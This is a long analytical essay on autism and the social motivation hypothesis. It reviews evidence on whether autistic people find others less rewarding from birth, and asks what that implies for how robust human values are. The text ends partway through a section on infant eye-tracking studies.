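# Autism, social reward and whether human values survive changes in innate drives

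## What would show that values survive a change in social reward?

People diagnosed with autism, a lifelong developmental condition, communicate and interact differently from non-autistic people and have restricted or repetitive patterns of behaviour and interest. According to the social motivation hypothesis, reviewed in *The social motivation theory of autism* (2012), autistic people find other people less rewarding from early in life, and this leads to their later social differences.

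If the hypothesis is right, autism is close to a natural experiment on human values. Social reward is psychologists' term for the pleasure or pull of other people's faces, attention, approval and company. If a person's sense of right and wrong depends closely on it, autistic people's values should differ widely from everyone else's. But values might stay much the same across a wide range of social reward, which is called value robustness here. The question belongs mainly to moral psychology and philosophy, though it also comes up in arguments about AI with human-like drives.

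### Who counts as autistic

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, relying mostly on what parents or caregivers report about a child's development and on what a professional observes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises against basing a diagnosis on any single tool. The usual criteria come from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A child must have persistent difficulty with the back-and-forth of social contact, with nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and with making and understanding relationships. The child must also show at least two of four other features: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sound, touch, pain or other sensations.

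The diagnostic criteria complicate the experiment. The manual lists "absence of interest in peers" as an example of difficulty with relationships, so a group of people with the diagnosis will show less social interest on average partly because clinicians use low social interest to make the diagnosis. The criteria also don't specify the cause. A child may avoid the playground because other children don't appeal to them, which is a difference in social reward, or for other reasons, such as painful noise or past attempts to join in that went badly.

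Autistic people also differ widely from one another. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, by Shaw, Williams and colleagues, counted one in 31 eight-year-olds as autistic across 16 US sites in 2022, with 3.4 boys for every girl. Of the autistic children with a record of cognitive ability, 39.6% had an intellectual disability (roughly an IQ of 70 or below). Autistic people range from those with university degrees and no obvious need for help to those with what some clinicians call profound autism, meaning everyday skills far below their age, together with either an IQ under 50 or little to no speech. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports that nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States have profound autism, compared with 27% under an earlier, looser definition.

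Researchers have not agreed on how to sort this variety into types. *How many autism subtypes are there?* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) listed studies from that year alone that proposed two, three or four subtypes, with little overlap between the schemes. *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (Carey, 2026) reported a prominent psychologist's call to overhaul the definition itself. An average over such a mixed group may describe few of its members. Some autistic people may get as much reward from company as anyone does, and their ordinary values would then be no evidence that values survive a change in social reward.

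### How reward could build values

Reward, as neuroscientists use the word, covers more than pleasure. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, defined rewards as objects or events that an animal approaches and consumes, that teach it to do so again, that count as good outcomes in its choices and that bring positive feelings. The teaching role matters most here. Learning runs on prediction error, the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward the learner expected. The Rescorla–Wagner model, the most influential early formula of this kind, updates an expectation $V$ after each experience:

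$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child expects nothing from sharing a toy but gets a smile worth 1 each time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the expectation rises to 0.2 after the first smile and 0.36 after the second, and eventually approaches 1. If smiles are worth half as much to the child, the expectation levels off at 0.5 however often the child shares. If the child instead learns at half the speed, the expectation still approaches 1, but more slowly. "Reduced social reward" could mean either a smaller reward or slower learning, and slower learning alone would leave an adult with the usual motives.

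Recordings from monkeys fit the formula well. Most dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire when an unexpected reward arrives, do not respond to a fully predicted one, and fire less when an expected reward fails to come. Schultz reported that, as the animal learns, the response moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) accept this core finding but point out that many dopamine neurons behave differently, and that animals also learn about their surroundings without a reward. A child might therefore learn what hurts other people just by watching them.

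Some rewards are innate, meaning that the genome builds the reward signal into the brain. Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, give food and a mother's closeness as examples. Other rewards, such as money or a thumbs-up on Facebook, become rewarding through association with something that already is. A person's social rewards are a mixture of innate and learned, so an adult who is indifferent to praise may have been born that way or may have learned that praise brings nothing else rewarding.

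Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated one way for a child to get lasting values out of such signals. Their learner moves around a grid of five squares by five. Each step forward costs it 0.045, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner then soon stops going to the square, since nothing rewards it any more. A second learner has meanwhile trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's approval, and it goes on rewarding itself:

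$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1 - P) \cdot R_i$$

$U$ is the learner's total reward, $R_e$ is the reward or cost from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's approval, and $R_i$ is the internal substitute. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This learner keeps going to the green square. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner for clearing a boulder out of a second player's path, and the learner took up that helpful goal too.

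Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume a learner that feels approval at full strength, but a rough calculation shows the effect of weakening it. At full strength, approval is worth 0.4, which offsets the penalty for almost nine steps forward. At half strength it offsets four, so the learner would still set out for nearby squares. At a tenth it is worth 0.04, less than the penalty for a single step, so the learner has no reason to move. In this toy world, then, an acquired value can survive a fairly large cut in social reward but collapse under a larger one. The simulation also failed in a different way when the internal model had only a twelfth of the usual training data. The learner went round in loops that the model scored highly, and reached the green square less often. A child who attended less to faces and praise might likewise get too few lessons and end up with distorted values rather than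 weak ones.

Approval is only one source of a child's values. Children also hear explicit rules and stories, reason about them, and may have innate reactions to another person's distress that don't depend on wanting company. The autism comparison might mainly show how well children can acquire values from these other sources alone.

### Judgments, choices and reasons

"Values" can mean at least three things, each with a different kind of evidence: what people judge right or wrong when asked; what they choose when the choice means losing money, time or standing; and the reasons that motivate them.

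Someone who finds a wallet full of cash may judge that the finder should return it and then keep it anyway. Or they may return it out of concern for the owner, respect for a rule, or hope of thanks, and an onlooker would see the same act in all three cases. If nobody will ever know who found the wallet, the person who wanted thanks may no longer return it.

Judgments are the easiest of the three to measure but probably the weakest evidence of robustness, because anyone who has learned what their culture approves of can give the expected answer without caring much about it. Choices that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, although a player who gives away money in a laboratory may want the experimenter's approval. Reasons matter most for robustness and are the hardest to measure. People's reports of their own motives are generally unreliable, so better evidence comes from varying the circumstances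 (who is watching, who benefits, whether a rule applies) and seeing which behaviour persists.

### The argument and its weak points

Laid out in steps, the argument goes as follows.

1. Autistic people get less social reward than non-autistic people.
2. The difference is innate. It precedes learning and does not come from a history of rejection or misunderstanding.
3. The two groups otherwise share much the same upbringing, language and culture.
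4. Researchers can measure the values of both groups with the same instruments.
5. The measured values turn out similar.

So human values do not depend closely on the strength of innate social reward.

Strong and weak dependence make different predictions about step 5. If values follow innate social reward closely, the groups should differ greatly on many measures, and the autistic people who find company least rewarding should have the most unusual values. If social reward is one input among several, or if a modest amount is enough, the differences should be small, and how rewarding people find company should predict little about their values. An intermediate position seems at least as plausible as either: values that depend on approval, such as care for one's reputation or loyalty to a group, might shift while concern about harm stays the same.

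Psychologists mostly measure how large a difference is with the effect size $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within a group. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these cut-offs are arbitrary. It is more intuitive to convert $d$ into the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. That chance is 50% when the groups don't differ, about 64% at $d = 0.5$ and about 71% at $d = 0.8$, so the two groups overlap heavily even when the difference is "large".

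Each step can fail. Social reward may differ less in autistic people than hypothesized, or differ in only some of them, in which case similar values would be unsurprising. The difference is also hard to measure. Many experiments compare responses to smiling faces with responses to money, but as Matyjek and colleagues point out, a smile is also innately rewarding, intangible and brief, while money is tangible and lasting, and people learn to find it rewarding. A difference between autistic and non-autistic people on such a task could come from any of these contrasts.

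The difference may also be real but acquired. Years of being teased or misread could lead a child to find people unrewarding, after early social rewards had already shaped the child's values. That would be evidence about a late loss of social reward, which values can survive much more easily than an early one.

If autistic and non-autistic people didn't share an upbringing, any difference in their values might come from culture. But a shared upbringing also means that autistic people can learn values that non-autistic people largely shaped, through parents, teachers and laws. Similar values would then show that one person's values can withstand altered drives inside an ordinary human society, but not that a whole society of people with such drives would have arrived at the same values.

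Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they are alike. A study with 32 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of $d = 0.5$, and a noisy questionnaire lowers that chance. Several null results from small studies are therefore weak evidence that values are robust. Claims of similarity need large samples, or many studies pooled, with enough precision to rule out differences that would matter.

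### What else differs between the groups

Besides a possible change in social reward, autism involves other differences, some of which could alter performance on moral tasks without any change in values. One such difference is in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Someone who misreads an intention may condemn an act that others excuse, even though they all hold the same principle about it. Cognitive empathy, which overlaps with theory of mind, is knowing what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy is being moved by those feelings. Someone may fail to notice that a friend is upset but care a great deal once told, and a test that scores only whether they notice will make them look callous.

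Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, is also common in autistic people but is distinct from autism. *Alexithymia in autism* gives an example from earlier research in which some autistic people, asked how they know when they are happy, answered "because I am laughing" or "because it's my birthday". Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, pooled studies that compared autistic and non-autistic people on a standard questionnaire. According to *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*, they estimated that 49.9% of autistic people and 4.9% of non-autistic people have alexithymia. Because this gap is so wide, a study that ignores alexithymia can easily attribute its effects to autism. This is a particular problem for research on motives, which often asks people to describe their feelings.

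Other confounds are more familiar. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often accompanies autism and could make choices more impulsive. IQ affects how well people follow a complicated story or the rules of an economic game. Moral judgment changes with age, so a comparison of children poorly matched for age may reflect differences in development. Bullying could leave people more alert to injustice, or more guarded with strangers, whatever their innate drives. Rigid thinking, which is among the diagnostic criteria for autism, might also produce strict judgments about rules independently of social reward.

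Researchers can match the groups on these things or adjust for them statistically, but either method can remove part of the effect they want to measure. Suppose low social reward leads a child to spend less time attending to people, and the child's theory of mind develops more slowly as a result. Poor theory of mind is then part of how altered reward affects moral judgment, and adjusting for it would remove that part of the effect. Which variables to adjust for depends on what causes what in development, which is in dispute.

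### Who takes part in the studies

Most research on autism leaves out a large share of autistic people. In *Selection bias on intellectual ability in autism research*, Russell, Mandy and colleagues (2019) reviewed 301 studies published in four leading autism journals in 2016. They estimated that 94% of the autistic participants had no intellectual disability, compared with about half of autistic people in worldwide estimates. In the studies that reported how much participants spoke, only 2% spoke little or not at all. The median study had 32 autistic participants. Of 187 later papers that cited studies with no intellectually disabled participants, 91% treated the findings as true of autism in general.

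Research on values is especially likely to leave out autistic people who speak little or have an intellectual disability, because moral dilemmas, questionnaires and bargaining games all rely on language. The omission also matters more here than in most fields. If values persist until social reward falls very low and then fail, as in the toy calculation above, the people who would reveal this might be among those researchers seldom test. We can't assume that they are, because speaking little does not imply little interest in people, and it need not imply little understanding either. *Autistic language abilities are vastly more complex than "verbal" or "nonverbal"* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 62,000 autistic people that supports assessing what a child understands separately from what the child can say. *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* (Kapp, 2023), a review, found that people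 with minimal speech can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and need nonverbal tests to show what they can do. Until researchers build such tests for moral judgment and generosity, findings about "autistic values" will mostly describe autistic people who speak and have no intellectual disability.

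## Do autistic people find other people less rewarding?

The argument that autism shows human values can survive changes in innate drives starts from the claim that autistic people find other people less rewarding. *The social motivation theory of autism*, by the psychologist Coralie Chevallier and four colleagues, makes the best-known case for this claim, drawing on experiments, brain scans and evolutionary biology. Researchers have compared autistic and non-autistic people in well over a hundred relevant experiments, and the results support some parts of the theory much better than others.

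### Three parts and a causal chain

Chevallier and colleagues divide social motivation into three parts. Social orienting is the tendency to notice people before other things. Social seeking and liking is the effort people make to have company and the pleasure they take in it. Social maintaining is what people do to keep a relationship going, such as greeting, flattering, or hiding a bad mood out of politeness.

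The review presents evidence that all three are weaker in autistic people. Autistic children looked more at the background of photographs than at the people in them. They responded less to praise and were less likely to help an experimenter who had dropped something. Half of autistic adults reported having no particular friends. Autistic people also used fewer greetings and farewells, and being watched seemed to affect them less.

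Chevallier and colleagues trace these differences to a circuit of three connected brain regions. The amygdala helps steer attention towards things that matter to an animal, such as eyes and faces. The ventral striatum tracks how much a person wants a reward. The orbitofrontal cortex puts different rewards on a common scale, so that someone can weigh an evening with friends against one with a book. They propose that this circuit responds abnormally to people in autism, perhaps partly because signalling by the hormone oxytocin is altered.

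The causal chain begins with an infant who gets little reward from people and so looks at and listens to them less. The infant then has fewer of the experiences that teach social skills, such as following a parent's gaze to a toy, possibly during a period when the brain is especially ready to learn from them. As a result, the child becomes less skilled at working out what others think and feel. An older account reverses the order: a child who can't make sense of people gradually loses interest in them. This matters for the question of values because, on the older account, the child could still find people about as rewarding as other children do when first learning right from wrong.

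Chevallier and colleagues derived several predictions from their version. If motivation comes first, almost all autistic people should have reduced social motivation, while only some should have trouble with theory of mind. Many autistic children and adults do pass tests of understanding other people's false beliefs and still show low social motivation, but this is weak support because low social motivation is partly built into the diagnostic criteria. The motivational difference should also appear earlier in life, which only studies of infants can settle. Attention to people should be linked to later social understanding in non-autistic children too, and there is some evidence that it is. Infants who attend more to people do better on theory-of-mind tasks as preschoolers, and some Romanian children who grew up in institutions with extreme social deprivation developed symptoms resembling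 autism.

The last prediction is that directing autistic people's attention to others should improve their performance, and it often does. Autistic adults who don't spontaneously anticipate what a mistaken person will do can reason about that person's belief as well as non-autistic adults when an experimenter asks them to. Autistic children follow another person's gaze when it helps them solve a task. Chevallier and colleagues count these results as support, but the results are also a problem for the last step in their causal chain, in which missed social learning impairs the ability to understand others. Adults who reason about beliefs this well when asked can't have missed too much of that learning.

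The hypothesis is also narrower than its name suggests. It concerns the motive to affiliate with people in general. According to Chevallier and colleagues, autistic children react to separation from their parents and reunion with them much as other children do, and autistic people generally want romantic and sexual relationships. They explain this by treating attachment and sexual desire as separate systems that evolved under older pressures. For the question of values this is an important exception. The reward in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation came from a caregiver, and a bond with a caregiver is what Chevallier and colleagues describe as intact. (Attachment and pleasure in a parent's approval may still come apart, as the weaker response to praise suggests.)

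### Looking at people and working to see them

Hedger, Dubey and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Social orienting and social seeking behaviors in ASD. A meta analytic investigation*, pooled 118 studies with 6,140 participants and analysed orienting and seeking separately. They left out social maintaining because the experiments on it vary too much to pool.

In a typical orienting experiment, a camera tracks a participant's eyes as they watch a screen with people on one side and moving geometric patterns on the other. Across 96 articles and 5,195 participants, autistic people looked at the people less, or later, than non-autistic participants did, with an average difference of $d = 0.50$. That is probably an overestimate, because studies that find a difference are easier to publish. When Hedger and colleagues estimated how many studies were missing and filled them in, the average fell to 0.35, which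 means that a random non-autistic participant has about a 60% chance of showing more social orienting than a random autistic one.

The gap did not detectably depend on age or on whether researchers had matched the groups for IQ, but it did depend on what was on the screen. It was 0.76 when people were interacting with each other, 0.45 when there was no interaction, and 0.29 when someone on the screen tried to engage the viewer. If autistic people look away because they find people unrewarding, we would expect the gap to be widest when a person addresses the viewer directly, but it was narrowest then. Hedger and colleagues suggest instead that following several people at once is mentally demanding, or that groups remind autistic people of unpleasant experiences in classrooms and workplaces.

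Looking is in any case a poor measure of reward. People stare at a wasp in the room without liking it, and someone may look away from a friend because eye contact is uncomfortable. Experiments on seeking come closer, since the participant has to do something to get the reward. Hedger and colleagues scored these by taking the gap between the groups for social rewards and subtracting the gap for non-social ones:

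$$d = \frac{N_s - A_s}{SD_s} - \frac{N_n - A_n}{SD_n}$$

$N$ and $A$ are the average efforts of the non-autistic and autistic groups, $SD$ is the spread within the groups, and the subscripts mark social ($s$) and non-social ($n$) rewards. Across 22 articles and 945 participants, the result was $d = 0.24$, or a 57% chance that a random non-autistic participant seeks social rewards more than a random autistic participant does. The result varied a good deal between tasks.

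| How the experiment measured seeking | Average $d$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between social and non-social clips | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
| Pressing a button to see more | 0.29 | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Accuracy when a reward is on offer | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.38 |
| Speed when a reward is on offer | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.23 |

Only the choice tasks show a clear difference. They may be the best measure, because participants do little except choose what they prefer. But only seven of the 28 results came from them, and a person who picks trains over faces may like trains more rather than faces less. IQ may also matter. The average difference was 0.51 where researchers had not matched the groups on nonverbal IQ and 0.04 where they had, so some of the apparent indifference to people could be difficulty with the task. None of these influences had a clear effect when Hedger and colleagues tested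 them together, which isn't surprising with so few studies.

If autistic people worked less hard for every kind of reward, the subtraction would cancel the two gaps and the score would be zero. The 0.24 therefore estimates only the difference specific to social reward.

### Smiles and coins in the scanner

Brain imaging can separate wanting a reward from liking it, while behaviour usually reflects both. Researchers usually use the incentive delay task, in which a cue tells the participant whether a reward is on offer. After a short wait, a target appears and the participant must press a button quickly to win. *Dynamic modeling in neurocognitive frameworks of childhood ADHD* explains that the wait lets researchers distinguish the brain's response to the prospect of a reward from its response to the outcome. They compare trials with and without a reward on offer, using changes in blood oxygen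 as an indirect sign of brain activity.

*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (Clements, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 imaging studies with 259 autistic and 246 non-autistic participants. Autistic people had a weaker response to social rewards than non-autistic people in the caudate, a part of the striatum, by $d = 0.25$. Their response to non-social rewards was weaker by almost as much, 0.22. They responded more strongly to things connected with the intense interests typical of autism, by 0.42, though the interval around that figure runs from 0.07 to 0.78. Only seven of the studies used social rewards, according to The Transmitter's *Reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features*. Gabriel Dichter, an autism researcher who wrote an editorial on the analysis, pointed out how few studies were available for it.

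A much larger single study, *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* (Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues, 2023), scanned 212 autistic and 181 non-autistic people aged 7 to 30 for the Longitudinal European Autism Project (LEAP). Earlier studies had 13 to 39 people in each group. Participants saw an upward arrow when a fast response would win a reward and a horizontal arrow when it wouldn't. The reward was a picture of a smiling woman in one task and of a £2 or €2 coin in the other. Slow responses led to a blurred image.

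Autistic participants had less activity in the ventral striatum than non-autistic participants while waiting for a reward ($d = 0.39$ on the left side, 0.44 on the right). The difference was not detectably larger for smiles than for coins. When the reward arrived, the autistic group's response was slightly stronger ($d = 0.23$), but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The two groups were equally fast and accurate. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that autistic people have a general reduction in wanting rewards, with no striking difference in liking them.

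This pattern looks more like slower learning than a smaller reward. If a smile were worth less to autistic people, the smile itself should produce a weaker response, and it didn't. Weak anticipation followed by a normal response suggests that the cue had not taken on the full value of the smile. Prediction error might also explain the slightly stronger response to the smile itself. Someone who expects 0.8 and receives 1 has an error of 0.2, while someone who expects only 0.6 has an error of 0.4. This is speculative, because the stronger response was unreliable and the participants had practised the task beforehand. But *Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) reviews separate evidence that autistic people learn more slowly from rewards, particularly social ones. If slow learning explains most of the difference, an autistic child may develop much the same motives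 as other children, only later.

Not every imaging study finds the difference in anticipation. In *Assessment of Reward-Related Brain Function After a Single Dose of Oxytocin*, a randomised trial, autistic and non-autistic participants who took a placebo did not differ in ventral striatum activity while waiting for social or monetary rewards, and the statistical analysis mostly gave moderate support for no effect. Oxytocin didn't change the response in either group. Chevallier and colleagues had called oxytocin a promising treatment, but *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* describes null or negative results from several studies. Those results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem, because if oxytocin doesn't change the response to reward, as in this trial, giving it to people can't test what a change in reward would do.

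### Is the difference specifically social?

The LEAP results are the best evidence that the reduction extends to money, but they don't rule out a slightly larger reduction for social rewards. Baumeister and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between the smile gap and the coin gap only if it explained at least about 1.1% of the relevant variation between people. The difference they observed explained 0.7% to 0.8%, with $p$-values of 0.08 and 0.10. They could easily have missed a modest effect specific to social rewards. Participants always did the smile task first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison.

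Responses to money are also hard to interpret. Unruh and Mosconi point out that people who don't manage their own finances may value money differently, and many autistic people have less financial independence. A weaker response to money could partly reflect less experience of spending it.

Other studies have tried to make the comparison fairer. *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards* reports an experiment in which 37 adults saw social and non-social images matched for pleasantness, intensity and basic visual properties. Those with more autistic traits rated the social images lower for pleasantness. This suggests a specifically social difference, although the sample was small and the study measured autistic traits rather than diagnosed autism. Unruh and Mosconi think the strongest evidence for a specifically social reduction in reward comes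 from a study that used personal images. Autistic participants had a weaker response to familiar faces in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that registers value, but an ordinary response to their favourite objects.

Another experiment in the same review used real touch and flavoured drinks instead of pictures. The autistic participants showed unusual responses in brain areas that process sensation, but not in the reward circuit. Real company involves noise, touch, unpredictable movement and quick changes of topic, which are all absent from a photograph of a smile. Unruh and Mosconi therefore question whether autistic people respond differently to social situations because they are social. They also propose a loop in which someone who struggles to keep track of a conversation in working memory has more conversations that go badly, and comes to find conversation less rewarding. In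 that case the reduced reward would be acquired, not innate.

Autistic people's strong response to special interests is hard to reconcile with a uniformly weak reward system. Unruh and Mosconi describe autistic people who get great satisfaction from their interests and show correspondingly strong brain responses. A child who would rather study train timetables than play with classmates may find classmates about as rewarding as other children do, but find timetables far more rewarding than classmates. The child would still spend less time with people and have fewer of the experiences from which social values might grow. The hypothesised loss of learning opportunities can therefore occur without reduced social reward.

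### Aloof, passive and "active but odd"

Chevallier and colleagues asked whether their hypothesis applies to everyone with the diagnosis. Clinicians have long described some autistic people as aloof, some as passive, and some as "active but odd", meaning they approach others eagerly but in unusual ways. The last group appears to be socially motivated.

In *Parsing the heterogeneity of social motivation in autism*, Chetcuti, Hardan, Spackman and colleagues (2025) compared autistic people with general population norms on separate facets of social motivation, and identified subgroups with deficits in different facets. One person may seldom notice others but enjoy their company, while another notices people but has little wish to join them. A single score for social motivation would make the two look alike. The difference could matter for research on values. Someone who enjoys approval but often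 misses it has the usual reward but fewer chances to learn from it. Someone who notices approval and doesn't care about it is much closer to lacking that reward, which is the case the argument needs.

Some of the experiments also suggest that the difference is limited to a subgroup of autistic people. Hedger and colleagues cite a study in which only some autistic toddlers preferred geometric patterns to people, and those toddlers had weaker language, cognitive and social skills than the rest. In LEAP, the reduced anticipation was clear in autistic people without marked ADHD symptoms. Those with such symptoms did not differ reliably from either the non-autistic group or the other autistic participants, so this is only a hint of a subgroup.

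If a weak response to social reward causes autistic traits, people with weaker responses should have more of those traits. Baumeister and colleagues looked for this relationship but did not find it, either across the whole sample or within each group. A meta-analysis of earlier, smaller studies had found a trend in the expected direction. The null result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an early difference in social reward could fade but leave lasting effects, and a five-minute task may be too crude to measure an individual's response accurately. It does mean that nobody can yet infer how rewarding a person finds other people from how autistic they are.

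### A broad test from 2026

Most studies use one kind of measure, so it is hard to know whether they all measure the same thing. *Social Motivation in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a June 2026 study by Li and colleagues, used several, according to a report by the medical education site Omnicuris. The researchers recruited 104 autistic and 192 non-autistic people aged 14 to 24 in Hong Kong and mainland China. Participants watched a film of people dancing and a film of moving shapes side by side. They also clicked open virtual locks to see short clips of smiling people or household objects, and rated their reasons for wanting friends. Their parents rated their social motivation, and some of the autistic participants answered open-ended questions about friendship.

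The autistic group scored lower on every type of measure. They looked less at the dancers, chose objects over smiling people, and gave lower ratings to reasons such as having fun with friends. Their parents also rated them as less socially motivated. This is fairly strong evidence of an average difference, since the difference appears in both tasks and self-reports.

The non-autistic participants had no consistent preference for smiling strangers over household objects, so the clips were not much of a reward for them either. The looking and clicking tasks agreed well with each other, but neither was clearly related, in either group, to how much people said they wanted friends. The mismatch therefore gives no reason to think that autistic people in particular misjudge their own motives. An interest in strangers' faces and a wish for friends are probably different things in everyone.

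In their answers to the open questions, many autistic participants described close friendships as a source of joy and belonging. They tended to prefer a few stable friends and shared activities. Some wanted more friends but found large groups exhausting or stressful. Only 32 people answered these questions, and all were willing to write about friendship, so their answers show that autistic people can have these experiences but are weaker evidence of how common they are.

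### Appearing uninterested and being uninterested

The psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar made the most prominent criticism of the hypothesis in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019). *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* summarises their case as three objections: autistic people say they want relationships, their behaviour has other explanations, and social motivation is not a property of one person alone.

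Jaswal and Akhtar relied heavily on what autistic people say and write about themselves. They examined avoiding eye contact, seldom pointing things out, making repetitive movements, and echoing other people's words, four behaviours that others often take as signs of indifference. Some autistic people explain that eye contact is overwhelming, or that they listen better when they look elsewhere. A child who rarely points may have trouble planning the movement. Repetitive movements can be calming, and repeating a phrase can be a way of staying in a conversation. An observer who scores any of these behaviours as low motivation may be mistaking discomfort or a motor difficulty for it.

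Their remaining objection is that other people's reactions can make an autistic person seem uninterested in company. Suppose a boy wants to play but doesn't look up when a classmate approaches. The classmate takes this as a rebuff and stops coming over, and the boy learns that approaches don't lead to play. A year later, an adult who sees him alone in the playground concludes that he has no social interest. *Assessment of Social Connection among Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults* describes widespread criticism of the hypothesis on similar grounds, namely that many autistic people are highly motivated to connect but face rejection.

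The article drew 32 published commentaries, some of which disputed the testimony. Some of the quoted statements came from people who communicate with a helper who holds their arm or a letter board. In controlled tests of the arm-holding method, known as facilitated communication, the words have usually turned out to be the helper's. This is a serious objection to those statements, but it doesn't apply to the many autistic people who speak or type on their own. Other commentators accepted that autistic people can be socially motivated but said self-report isn't enough to show it, and looked instead to nonverbal signs in early life. There was also a moral reply that if some autistic people do have little interest in company, they are no less human, and critics shouldn't feel obliged to explain that lack of interest away.

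Autistic people's testimony is good evidence that many of them want friends, but weaker evidence of how strong their social reward signal is. A person may want friends because they enjoy company, because they are lonely, because they need someone to play chess with, or because everyone around them treats friendship as part of a good life. Laboratory studies measure reward more directly, but a person's response to pictures of smiling strangers is little guide to how much they enjoy an old friend's company.

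This testimony may also be unrepresentative. Autistic people who write memoirs or volunteer for interviews may be more interested in others than those who don't, and those who speak little are mostly absent from both this literature and the experiments. Jaswal and Akhtar have shown that nobody should infer indifference from a child's averted eyes, but not that autistic people generally find social contact as rewarding as non-autistic people do. The lower self-ratings in Li and colleagues' study suggest that, on average, they may not.

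### How large, how general and how specific?

Most of the average differences lie between about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, whether researchers measure eye movements, effort or brain activity. At that size, the groups overlap so much that a large minority of autistic people score above the typical non-autistic person. An effect size also doesn't translate into a percentage of lost reward, because its unit is the spread between people. In LEAP, the autistic group's average signal in the ventral striatum during anticipation was about 30% lower than the non-autistic group's. That signal reflects blood oxygen and is not a scale of pleasure, but if reward did fall by 30%, the reduction would be smaller than the 50% after which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner would still set out for nearby squares. A general theory that values depend on social reward could therefore still be true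 even if people with so mild a reduction have ordinary values.

The reduction seems fairly general across ordinary rewards, since it covers coins as well as smiles, but it doesn't extend to special interests, and attachment to parents appears intact. It is less certain whether there is an additional reduction specific to people. The choice tasks and the study of familiar faces suggest there is, LEAP did not detect one, and the speed and accuracy tasks suggest there isn't. These results are hard to reconcile because the methods differ, but a small social reduction on top of a general one would fit nearly all of them.

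The average autistic participant is therefore a rather weak test of whether values need social reward. A stronger test would select autistic people who get little reward from company on several independent measures, don't avoid it because of anxiety or sensory discomfort, and have had little interest in it since early childhood. It would then examine their values separately from those of other autistic people.

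## Is the difference there from birth?

The argument holds only if autistic people's reduced social reward is innate, rather than a result of painful noise or rejection. Researchers have studied newborns, older infants and twins to find out where the difference comes from. Nearly all of these studies measure where babies look, because it is much harder to measure how much a baby enjoys a face.

An innate difference can first appear after birth. Genes can alter a reward signal that only starts working later in life, as sexual desire does, so a newborn who looks at faces as other newborns do may still have an innate difference. A difference that is present at birth may be in eyesight or muscle control rather than in reward.

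### Newborns with an autistic brother or sister

Clinicians seldom diagnose autism before a child is about three, so researchers follow the younger siblings of autistic children, roughly one in five of whom turn out to be autistic. *Difference in Visual Social Predispositions Between Newborns at Low- and High-risk* (Di Giorgio, Frasnelli and colleagues, 2016) tested 13 such siblings and 16 newborns with no autistic close relatives, all 6 to 10 days old. Each baby sat on an experimenter's lap and saw two images side by side. In one task, both images were white head shapes with three black squares, arranged like eyes and a mouth in one and upside down in the other. In another task, each image showed 13 small squares, which moved like the joints of a walking hen in one and at random in the other.

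The siblings spent more of their time looking at the upside-down face and the random motion than the other newborns did. The groups did not reliably differ when shown a face looking at them beside a face looking away, or the walking hen beside a rigidly rotating one.

This is weak evidence about autism. Only two or three of the 13 siblings would be expected to become autistic, so a difference in the group average more likely reflects something that many siblings share, or chance. The significant $p$-values ranged from 0.016 to 0.041, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons.

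*Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tasks at four months. The siblings preferred the face that looked at them, while the other infants had no preference. The researchers interpret this as a delay, with siblings acquiring at four months a preference that other babies have at birth and then outgrow. But the newborn experiment had found no reliable group difference on that task, so the delay is speculative. The researchers also describe a study by Bradshaw and colleagues in which siblings and other babies paid similar attention to a live face and voice at one week old, with marginal differences at two to three months and none at four and five months. Together with two studies of newborns that Kapp cites (below), this makes it more likely that social attention is ordinary at birth than that it differs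 from the start.

### Looking at eyes in the first two years

The best-known infant study is Jones and Klin's *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (2013). They enrolled 110 infants, 59 of them siblings of autistic children, and tracked the infants' eyes at ten ages between 2 and 24 months as the infants watched videos of a caregiver. Thirteen turned out to be autistic, but only two of these were girls, so the analysis compared 11 autistic boys with 25 non-autistic boys.

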